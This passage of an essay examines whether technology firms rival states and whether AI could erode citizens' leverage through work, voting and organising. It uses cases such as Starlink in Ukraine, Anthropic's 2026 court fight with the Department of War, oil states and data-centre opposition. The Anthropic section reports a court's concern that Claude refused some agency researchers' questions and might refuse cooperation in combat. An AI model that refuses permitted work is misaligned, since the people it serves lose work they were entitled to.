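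In April 2021 China's market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its platform. Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had to restructure under the central bank's supervision, and in January 2023 Alibaba's co-founder Jack Ma gave up control of Ant. Wealth and a huge customer base therefore do not protect a company from every state. The case is weaker evidence about democracies, because the Chinese authorities did not have to persuade voters or independent courts. Merchants may well have benefited from the fine, but it gave Chinese citizens no new means of challenging either Alibaba or the government.

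### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX prevailed in a case involving Starlink, its satellite internet service. The political scientist Bremmer recounts in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine within days in early 2022 and kept the country online as Russian forces advanced. Months later, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to Crimea so that it could attack Russian naval vessels with submarine drones. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

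Some of these facts are in dispute. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally stated that he had told engineers to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast. Musk replied that coverage there had never been on and that he had declined an emergency request to activate it, and Isaacson accepted the correction. Cutting off an ally mid-operation would have been much more aggressive than declining to extend service. Isaacson also describes Musk discussing the matter with senior American officials, but that does not show that the Pentagon asked him to enable the attack.

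In either version, a military operation depended on one executive's decision. Ukraine could plead or look for another supplier, but no comparable service existed, and it had no legal authority over an American company. The United States had that authority and could have used contracts, export rules or emergency powers over industry. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink services in Ukraine. The episode therefore supports the premise for a state that depends on a foreign supplier, but it is much weaker evidence that SpaceX could defy the US government.

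### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the AI developer Anthropic refused a demand from the US Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

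Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to fight autonomously, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. The restrictions were only contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used the model.

Anthropic relied mainly on refusing, although Amodei offered to help the department switch to another supplier. The department could make much stronger threats. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he said, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that can exclude a company from defence contracts. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are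 hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second implies that it is essential.

Hegseth also told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. Having several AI developers makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms to a government or refuse its demands.

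Anthropic did not give way. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. In early March the department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. The company challenged the designations in two courts.

The California court ruled largely in Anthropic's favour on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had backed away from its main technical claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to models already in use, and was discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model. The judge considered those discussions inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. She accepted that the department could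 choose its own suppliers.

A month later, on 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains how both rulings can stand. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The statute in the Washington case covers the same kind of risk from "any person", so the appeals court did not need to find that Anthropic had hostile intentions. It concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, and that the department had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

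According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority pointed to researchers at one agency whose questions Claude would not answer, and to Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. They thought it reasonable to fear that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The dissenting judge read the statute as requiring malicious intent. The evidence about the refusals seems thin if it refers to an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the California court also discussed, because that agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

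The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* describes a split result. A permanent injunction blocks the designation that the California court rejected, but the other designation remains in force, and defence contractors must keep complying with it. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It argued that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive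 Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The department did not get Claude without restrictions. Anthropic kept its two restrictions but lost a major customer, and it gave the court evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Although Anthropic is a leading AI firm, its own government clearly still had power over it.

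People who want states to check technology firms may still find the case uncomfortable, because one of the disputed restrictions was on surveillance of the public. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues in support of the department that a supplier of critical military technology may criticise the government or decline its business, but should not keep control over lawful uses of the technology. Elected officials have a better claim than a company to decide military policy, but that claim is weaker where the law has not caught up with the technology, and Amodei said it had not caught up on surveillance. The claim also does not explain why the government went beyond choosing another supplier and tried to stop unrelated businesses from dealing with Anthropic.

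### Do technology firms have a form of sovereignty?

Bremmer calls a world in which technology firms rival states "technopolar". When he introduced the idea in 2021, he argued that the largest firms exercise a form of sovereignty over digital space, because they build it and decide what people can do there. He thought states might reassert control over a fragmented internet, or firms might displace states as the main authorities.

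In 2025 Bremmer revised this view. The firms had become more powerful, he wrote, but governments had also reasserted their power. The United States had banned exports of advanced chips and paid companies to move production home, while China had brought its technology sector under control. Companies that relied on open world markets, such as Apple and Tesla, suffered, and those with close ties to the American government, such as Microsoft and Palantir, thrived. He now describes two poles. In China the firms serve the Communist Party, and in the United States a few firms and their leaders have growing influence over the government.

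Other scholars had doubted the original thesis from the start. The political scientist Stephen Walt replied in 2021 that states would remain more powerful than companies because only states control territory and armed force. *Underground Empire* (2023), by Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, went further, describing how the United States turned privately built networks for payments, data and chips into tools for spying on other countries and coercing them. On this view, a powerful American company often extends the reach of the American state. The chip export bans are consistent with this, because they let Washington decide where Nvidia, one of the world's most valuable companies, could sell its best products.

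The critics are right that "sovereign" is the wrong word for these firms. Sovereignty normally means final authority within a territory, and a company that a government can break up or shut out of its market does not have that. A large platform can set rules for its users and remove them, but it is subject to the law. For a small country that depends on a foreign platform, the difference between that power and sovereignty may matter little. The critics' argument is weaker against Bremmer's later view, because a government can direct firms in some matters while the firms' owners direct the government in others.

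### When the state and the firm work together

Cohen argues that the technology industry's most powerful founders want to reshape the state rather than weaken it, even though many of them praise deregulation. In her view, they need the state to be strong and rich because their wealth depends on it. She distinguishes this from ordinary regulatory capture, in which firms steer public rules or regulators towards their own interests. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, through which Musk set out to reorganise the federal administration in 2025. Bremmer adds that Musk had spent nearly $300 million to help elect Trump and kept control of his companies during his time there.

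A more recent example is Project Meridian, a panel that Hegseth commissioned on 30 September 2026 to recommend how the United States should keep its military advantage. International Business Times UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that its leaders include Musk and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. They work under Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the government. Three watchdog groups sued in November, alleging that the panel broke a law on open meetings, access to records and balanced membership. On 23 November a federal judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve its records. Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reports that she would not rely on the government's promise to keep them.

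The lawsuit is unresolved, and the nonprofit corporation running the project says taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. Musk's company also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's. The conflict of interest is obvious, but no published evidence links the panel to Anthropic's exclusion seven months earlier.

A partnership between firms and the state may leave citizens worse off than if either side defeated the other. If firms defeated the state, they would still need someone to supply courts, police and armies. If the state subdued the firms, it might lack the technical skill to use their systems fully, and in a constitutional democracy it would still have to respect people's rights. In a partnership, the firm contributes data, compute and expertise, and the state contributes money and lawful force. Official secrecy can then hide the firm's work from journalists, while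 trade secrecy can hide how a government system works from the people it is used to judge.

When firms and the state cooperate, citizens also lose the ability to use one against the other. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI break into a locked iPhone, and the government has often taken technology companies to court on consumers' behalf. Suppose the state and the public would each fail to correct half of all serious abuses by firms, and that they fail independently. A quarter of the abuses would then go uncorrected. If the state takes part in the abuses, only the public is left to object, and half go uncorrected. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning applies to any two checks that used to be separate.

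Financial ties can have a similar effect without any secret agreement. In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. If the government now imposes a fine or a rule that lowers Intel's share price, its own stake loses value.

Cooperation between governments and companies can be beneficial. It has produced vaccines and power grids, and a government that is a large customer can demand safety standards that no individual could negotiate. Cooperation is most dangerous when it also escapes scrutiny by the courts, the legislature and the press. In the United States it has not completely escaped that scrutiny. The judge in California ruled against the president, watchdog groups got an order to preserve Project Meridian's records, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting a competitor.

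Governments and the firms they work with can also fall out. When Musk and Trump quarrelled in public in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the International Space Station, then withdrew the threat within hours.

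## Would citizens keep their leverage if their work were no longer needed?

Musk's threat had force because NASA relied on his spacecraft. Ordinary people also have leverage because others rely on their work, although most have it only in large numbers. If AI did that work, they would have less to withhold. That is one way the argument's third premise, a decline in people's capacity to respond, could come true.

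### Voting, buying and doing the work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in six claims. Economies, states and cultures are currently fairly well *aligned*, meaning that they give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue. People keep them aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought. Replacing that labour and thought with AI would weaken both kinds of influence. AI would also be better than people at pursuing any harmful goals that the systems already reward. Because the systems affect one another, a failure in one makes failures in the others more likely. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may be unable to feed themselves.

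Implicit influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A café customer gets coffee without campaigning for it because farmers, hauliers and baristas are paid to provide it, and she can pay because somebody wants her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour, according to Kulveit and colleagues. If AI did the work, most people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence as customers. They would also lose the ability to threaten a strike. An industry that people refuse to work for on moral grounds could use AI instead.

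States also depend on people to pay taxes, apply the law, and serve as soldiers and police. Soldiers and police come from the population and can refuse an order to fire on it. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security services. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that drew its revenue from AI profits and its force from autonomous weapons would have less to fear from an angry public, especially if AI surveillance also let it stop protests early.

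AI could displace workers even if nobody wants that outcome. A firm that insists on close human oversight may lose business to competitors that don't. Employers must pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for human workers, while AI carries few equivalent costs. Students may avoid training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI more likely to take those jobs. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise during the early stages of automation and collapse before AI can do every task. If that model is right, rising wages are poor evidence that wages won't later collapse.

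Companies can also turn economic power into political power. The tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence legislation and public attitudes, and AI companies already have a reason to lobby against rules that would cost them money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a common proposal, having the state tax these companies and share out the proceeds, would make people even more dependent on the state's goodwill. Citizens who once financed the government would live on its payments, which would give the government leverage over them.

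One weakness in this account is that institutions have often treated indispensable people terribly. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, who had no vote and no right to leave. After the Black Death, labour was scarce across much of Europe. Serfdom declined in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe tightened it over the following centuries. Usefulness gives people leverage only if they can refuse to work, which depends on law, force and whether they can act together. If AI made people's work worthless, they would lose something to bargain with, but they would not automatically lose their legal rights.

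### The comparison with oil states

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. It argues that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. Silicon Valley firms gave engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and little from taxing its citizens' work, has less reason to invest in its people. Resource-rich countries tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern known as the resource curse.

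Drago and Laine predict an "intelligence curse", in which states and companies that get their revenue from AI lose their incentive to invest in people. Parents may still want human teachers, they write, but the government will have no economic reason to fund schools. They say the curse will be taking hold when rich countries' revenue looks more like that of resource states. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

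Some who compare AI to oil wealth expect AI to weaken citizens' leverage more, because oil states still need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army. Oil also runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

The essays also give evidence that rulers' choices matter a great deal. They quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had long-serving autocrats and earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute the welfare states of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that a ruler can take back what he granted under threat,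 and that a state with advanced AI could spot nearly every threat in time.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, overstates the comparison. It says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is plainly wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman.

### Does oil make countries less democratic?

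Political scientists have argued about this for 25 years. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) analysed 113 states between 1971 and 1997, scoring each from 0 to 10 (most democratic). He estimated how a country's score varied with its oil exports five years earlier, as a share of GDP, after accounting for income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and the country's previous score. Each additional percentage point of GDP from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 points lower. Oil exports equalled about 45% of GDP in Angola and Nigeria, which implies scores roughly 1.5 points lower.

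Some of Ross's other results fit the argument about leverage. Food exports, which employ far more people than oil and bring governments less revenue, did not have oil's antidemocratic effect. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from taxes on goods, income and profits, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. This is consistent with the idea that people who pay taxes demand a say in return, but most of the effect must have had other causes.

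Oil also had less effect on democracy in richer countries. In Ross's model, a discovery that added $10 billion a year in exports lowered the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He saw no loss of democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States after large discoveries.

In a footnote to the same article, Ross reports that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he used fixed effects, a method that compares each country with itself over time. This is a serious problem because countries with oil may differ from those without it for reasons unrelated to oil, such as colonial history, and fixed effects remove the differences that stay constant. Haber and Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), applied this method to data going back to 1800 and found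 no resource curse. By their count, resources had helped democracy or made no difference to it in 45 of 53 resource-reliant states.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong evidence of a curse before the late 1970s but found a pronounced curse afterwards, even with fixed effects. A few international companies had kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better contracts and began to receive the money themselves. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross also criticised Haber and Menaldo for judging oil states by their own slow progress towards democracy, without comparing it with the much greater progress of countries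 without oil.

Smith and Waldner argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that any curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, some of which might not exist as separate states without oil. After correcting for this, they find no evidence of a curse and some signs that oil has recently helped some new democracies to last. Research by Thad Dunning, described in *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, found that oil-rich countries in Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours.

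The evidence therefore supports only a modest version of the resource curse. Oil money probably helped some autocrats stay in power after the 1970s, but there is much less evidence that it destroys established democracies. Norway, the best-known example, had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a competent civil service and little corruption, long before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. In an economic model described by Princeton University, regions with more education and social trust before extraction begins are much more likely to escape the curse, but a shock such as a fall in commodity prices can push even a healthy region into dependence that is hard to leave. Venezuela lived on oil as a democracy for four decades, then lost its democracy under Hugo Chávez and his successor.

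### Where AI differs from oil

On Andersen and Ross's account, it matters who receives the profits from AI. Today they go mainly to private companies, as oil profits did before the 1970s, and most governments still depend on taxing people. A state that taxed AI companies heavily enough to live on the proceeds would look more like a modern oil state. If it left the profits with the companies, it would still need its taxpayers, but the companies would have more money to spend on politics. Oil is a poor guide to the second case, because the big oil companies mostly drilled in foreign countries.

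It also matters whether a country is already a democracy when the revenue arrives. The United States would enter an AI boom as an established democracy and China as a one-party state. The evidence from oil suggests that AI revenue is more likely to help the Chinese Communist Party stay in power than to end American elections.

But every oil state has still needed soldiers, officials and oil workers. In autumn 1978, strikes by Iranian oil workers cut production from about 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million, and the Shah fled a few months later. Venezuelan oil workers and managers went on strike against Chávez in December 2002. Production collapsed, but he dismissed some 18,000 of them, found replacements and stayed in power. Even in a country that depends on oil, a few workers can have enormous leverage for as long as nobody can replace them. If AI could replace them within days,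 citizens would probably have less leverage than they have had in oil states.

### What a strike can win

A toy example with invented numbers shows why labour's contribution to output matters. The output lost in a strike is roughly

loss = Y × s × f × t

where Y is a year's output, s is the share of output that labour produces, f is the fraction of workers who strike and t is the fraction of the year they stay out. Suppose that output is 100 and 20% of workers strike for a tenth of a year. If labour produces 60% of output, the strike costs 100 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.2. If labour produces only 10%, the same strike costs 0.2.

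Employers who cared only about this loss would concede up to 1.2 to avoid the strike in the first economy, but no more than 0.2 in the second. If the strikers wanted a safety law that would cost employers 1, these employers would accept it in the first economy but not in the second, where the law would cost them five times as much as the strike.

Strikes for higher pay lose less leverage. If workers earn what they produce, the strikers' combined annual pay is 12 in the first economy and 2 in the second, so the most they could win is 10% of a year's pay in either case. A decline in labour's share most weakens strikes over matters that affect the whole of society, such as whether to build a dangerous technology.

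The example leaves out other important sources of leverage. Citizens can vote for the safety law instead of striking for it, and courts can enforce existing laws. Workers may also own part of the capital that replaces them, for instance through pension funds, and shareholders can vote too. The formula also treats all workers as equally easy to do without, although some are much harder to do without than others.

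In October 2024 about 45,000 dockworkers, roughly 0.03% of American workers, closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. Analysts at JPMorgan estimated that the strike cost $3.8 billion to $4.5 billion a day, or about 5% of the country's daily output, though the ports would have made up some of that later. The dockworkers won a 62% pay rise over six years. A few months later, after threatening another strike, their union secured a contract that bars fully automated equipment and protects jobs when ports introduce new technology.

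Other workers have won limits on AI itself. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for 148 days in 2023. Their contract stops studios from crediting AI as a writer or requiring writers to use it, though writers may use it with the studio's consent. Video game performers ended an eleven-month strike in 2025 with rules on consent and disclosure for digital copies of their voices and bodies. All of these workers bargained while employers still needed them. Their contracts will expire, the dockworkers' in 2030, and the next negotiations will depend on what AI and robots can do by then.

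### How much employers still need workers

Labour still receives more than half of American income. Kulveit and colleagues use a figure of 60%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a narrower measure that covers only nonfarm businesses. By that measure, labour's share was above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century and fell to about 54% in late 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Much of the decline came before ChatGPT. Economists disagree about the causes, which may include trade, weaker unions, the rise of very profitable large firms and the way statisticians count self-employed income. In the toy example, a fall from 60% to 54% reduces the cost of the strike only from 1.2 to 1.08.

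Employment figures might give an earlier warning. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no evidence that AI had displaced workers across the economy. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This age group's employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

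The gap had grown from 15% a year earlier. It came mostly from reduced hiring, not dismissals, and was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. This kind of loss is hard to resist. A union can fight to save its members' jobs, but people who were never hired cannot strike and may not know that AI was the reason.

Whether AI caused the gap is uncertain. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) presents its findings as descriptive. The gap persists when the economists leave out technology firms or account for rising interest rates and remote work, and it kept widening well after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before most people used generative AI. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

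Fortune reported that critics objected as soon as the first version appeared in 2025. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing slightly weakens the AI explanation, because OpenAI released ChatGPT only on November 30 that year.

Other studies have found very little change. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours, with estimates precise enough to rule out changes of more than a percent or two. Their surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents became common, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. In October 2025 researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that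 the mix of American occupations had been changing only slightly faster than during earlier waves of computerisation, and that the change had started before ChatGPT was released.

The evidence so far gives some reason to worry about people starting their careers, who already had the least leverage, but it doesn't show that employers have stopped needing people in general. The larger loss of leverage that Kulveit and colleagues describe is still a prediction about more capable AI.

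### Whether the vote would be enough

In a democracy, an unemployed person's vote counts as much as an engineer's, and in the most extreme scenario the unemployed would be a large majority. Pensioners already show that people can have political influence after they stop working. In July 2024 the British government announced that it would withdraw winter fuel payments from about 10 million pensioners. The pensioners did not threaten to withhold any work, but after a long public backlash the government restored the payments to about 9 million pensioners in June 2025.

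But pensioners have allies that a whole population without jobs would lack. Most workers have older relatives and expect to retire, so cutting pensions also angers people whose work the government needs. Many pensioners also have homes and savings and can say they paid for their pensions while they worked, unlike a 22-year-old who has never found a job.

Votes also depend on officials to count them, judges to rule on disputes and soldiers to obey the winner. Kulveit and colleagues fear that elections could continue but matter less, because AI systems would advise politicians and draft and interpret laws. An elected government might also be less willing to share AI wealth if rival states spent theirs on more computing power and weapons. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Drago and Laine, gives an ancient example of how such competition can change politics. Bronze was scarce, so the few warriors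 who had bronze weapons and chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to equip large armies of ordinary people, and power became less concentrated.

These replies make a stronger case that voting rights could weaken over decades than that they would fail quickly. While the economy and the army still needed people, voters who saw the danger could vote for protections such as a legal share in the profits of AI. Alaska has something like this on a small scale. The state has relied largely on oil revenue since the late 1970s, has no personal income tax, and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend from its oil fund. Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half in 2016, which infuriated many voters, and in 2018 the state elected Mike Dunleavy, who promised to restore it in full. Legislators have still paid less than the old formula would require.

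## Can people still organise when firms own the tools they organise with?

The cut to Alaska's dividend was unusually easy to oppose, because it cost every resident about $1,000 in the same year and everyone knew who had made it. Most losses that a large population shares are smaller, slower or harder to trace. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people often fail to act against such losses even when they agree about them. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing, so each person is tempted to leave the work to others. A small group with large stakes can organise more easily, because one member may gain enough to make paying for the whole effort worthwhile.

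Suppose a new rule would earn five technology firms $200 million each and cost 100 million people $20 each. The public would lose $2 billion, twice the firms' combined gain. Suppose also that every $1 million either side spends raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. A firm that spends $1 million gains 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million, on average, so it will spend the money even if the other four firms do nothing. A citizen who gives $1 raises the public's chance of winning by one in a hundred million, which is worth $20 to the public as a whole but only $0.0000002 to her.

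People join campaigns more often than this arithmetic predicts, out of anger, duty or friendship. Olson described two ways round the problem. An organisation can offer its members something that outsiders don't get, as unions do with insurance and legal help, or a large group can form as a federation of small ones. The internet added a third by reducing the time and money needed to take part to almost nothing. This helps a scattered public much more than it helps five firms whose lobbyists can meet in one room, so the public also loses more if someone takes the tool away.

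### When an app disappears

On 17 September 2021, the first day of voting in Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed the Smart Voting app from their Russian app stores. The app was run by the team of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition politician. It told voters in each district which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party, United Russia, so that the party's opponents would not split their votes.

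The government drove that decision. A Russian court had already declared Navalny's organisations extremist, and officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. The Washington Post later reported that agents had gone to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and told her to get the app removed within 24 hours or go to prison. United Russia kept its two-thirds majority, but the election was restricted in so many other ways that nobody can say how much the app would have changed the result.

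American officials used milder pressure in 2025. ICEBlock let people report sightings of officers from Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) to other users nearby, and its developer, Joshua Aaron, said it had more than a million users. Apple removed it on 2 October, and Attorney General Pam Bondi said that day that her department had demanded the removal. Officials said the app endangered officers, and that a gunman who had attacked an ICE office in Dallas the week before had searched for apps of this kind. But Apple also removed Eyes Up, which collected videos of ICE operations as evidence and for which the safety argument is much weaker. Google took down similar apps and said the Justice Department had not asked it to.

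No court had ordered Apple to do anything, and its American staff did not face prison. Aaron sued the government in December, arguing that officials had unconstitutionally coerced the company. Whether or not that is right, Apple had more room to refuse than Google's executive in Moscow did, so it bears more of the responsibility.

Companies can also act for their own purposes. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia to resist a bill that would make it pay publishers. The block also took down the pages of charities and state health departments, which Facebook called a mistake. Within a week the government had agreed to amend the bill, and Facebook restored the pages.

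In both app cases, a government wanted the app removed, and concentration made that easier. Officials who want to suppress a thousand independent websites have to find and pressure a thousand owners. But most smartphone users get their apps from two companies, and American iPhone owners can hardly install anything that Apple rejects. This can weaken the public's ability to organise even if the firms have no political aims of their own.

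### Surveillance and protest in China

Facial recognition can discourage people from protesting even if they have found each other. The best-known evidence is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports and matched them by place with almost 3 million government contracts. In the quarter after unrest, local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

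It is harder to tell whether the cameras worked. Officials buy them where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make cameras look as if they cause protests. The economists got round this by using the weather, which officials cannot control and which affects how willing people are to gather outdoors. In simplified form, they estimated

U = aW + b(W × C)

where U is unrest, W is how favourable the weather is and C is how much facial-recognition AI the area has already bought. A positive a means that good weather brings more protest, and a negative b means that it does so less where there is more AI. They found this pattern. The suppliers benefited too, producing about 49% more software in the two years after winning a government contract than before it. Some of that software was for commercial customers, so selling political control also helped the firms to innovate.

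This is good evidence that surveillance suppressed some protest, but it does not measure how many people stayed at home out of fear. News reports are also an imperfect record of unrest in a country that censors them. Surveillance did not prevent the protests against Covid restrictions in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities in November 2022. Police later traced some participants through their phones, but the government dropped most of the restrictions within two weeks, partly because it was losing control of the virus.

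The results are weak evidence about democracies. Chinese police can detain people just for attending a protest, so anyone a camera identifies there can lose their freedom. Where courts protect the right to assemble, the same camera may deter far fewer people. It would become more threatening if those protections weakened, because the equipment would already be in place.

### Bargaining alone

Employers have used data against organisers in democracies as well. In 2020 Business Insider revealed that Whole Foods, Amazon's supermarket chain, scored its stores by how likely their workers were to unionise. The scores were based partly on a store's racial diversity and its distance from the nearest union office. A manager with these scores can act before most employees have discussed a union.

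A less deliberate obstacle to organising comes from *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate and pay workers. Factory workers on the same hourly wage had an obvious shared demand, which was to raise it. Uber's software calculates an offer for each trip, and two drivers may see different offers for similar work. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this algorithmic wage discrimination. A driver who earns less this month may not know whether everyone's pay has fallen or only hers, and she has no easy way to find out without a foreman to ask or a canteen where drivers can compare pay.

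Customers can have the same problem. In December 2025, Consumer Reports and the think tank Groundwork Collaborative had 437 volunteers check the prices of identical groceries on the delivery service Instacart at the same time. Prices for the same item differed by as much as 23%. Instacart said it had varied prices at random, without using personal data. No shopper could have discovered the differences alone. Once the volunteers pooled their results, Instacart ended its price tests within two weeks.

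AI assistants could further separate people who share a grievance. An employee who asks a chatbot about unpaid overtime may get accurate advice, but a colleague with the same problem never hears about it. A company could also use an AI agent to settle thousands of complaints one by one, offering each person just enough to prevent a joint claim. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence yet that either has reduced organising.

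Workers managed by algorithms have organised anyway. In 2019 drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps together just before flights landed, so that the software would detect a shortage and raise fares. In 2022 Amazon warehouse workers on Staten Island, whose pace the company tracks with software, voted 2,654 to 2,131 to unionise. Amazon contested the result and refused to bargain. Massachusetts voters gave ride-hailing drivers a route to union bargaining in 2024, and California's legislature did the same in 2025. These workers could still withhold their labour, but doing so may give workers less leverage as AI replaces them.

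### Local campaigns against data centres

The clearest evidence that people can still organise against technology firms comes from American towns. The harms these firms cause are usually scattered, but a data centre concentrates some of them in one place. The people who face the noise, the demand for water and possibly higher electricity bills live near enough to one another to meet in person. In February 2026, more than 300 residents of New Brunswick, New Jersey, came to a council meeting in a room built for 80. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) reports that the council voted unanimously to remove data centres from the site's permitted uses, less than two weeks after the project became public.

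Data Center Watch, Heatmap Pro and Carbon Direct publish most of the national counts. Data Center Watch includes projects that opposition has only delayed, and its *Q1 2026* reports the highest quarterly number. Data Center Watch's total for 2025 appears in Fortune (2026), and its total for the second quarter of 2026 appears in Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap Pro counts cancellations, and its figures appear in Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Carbon Direct (2026), a climate consultancy, has since changed its name to Relae, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026).

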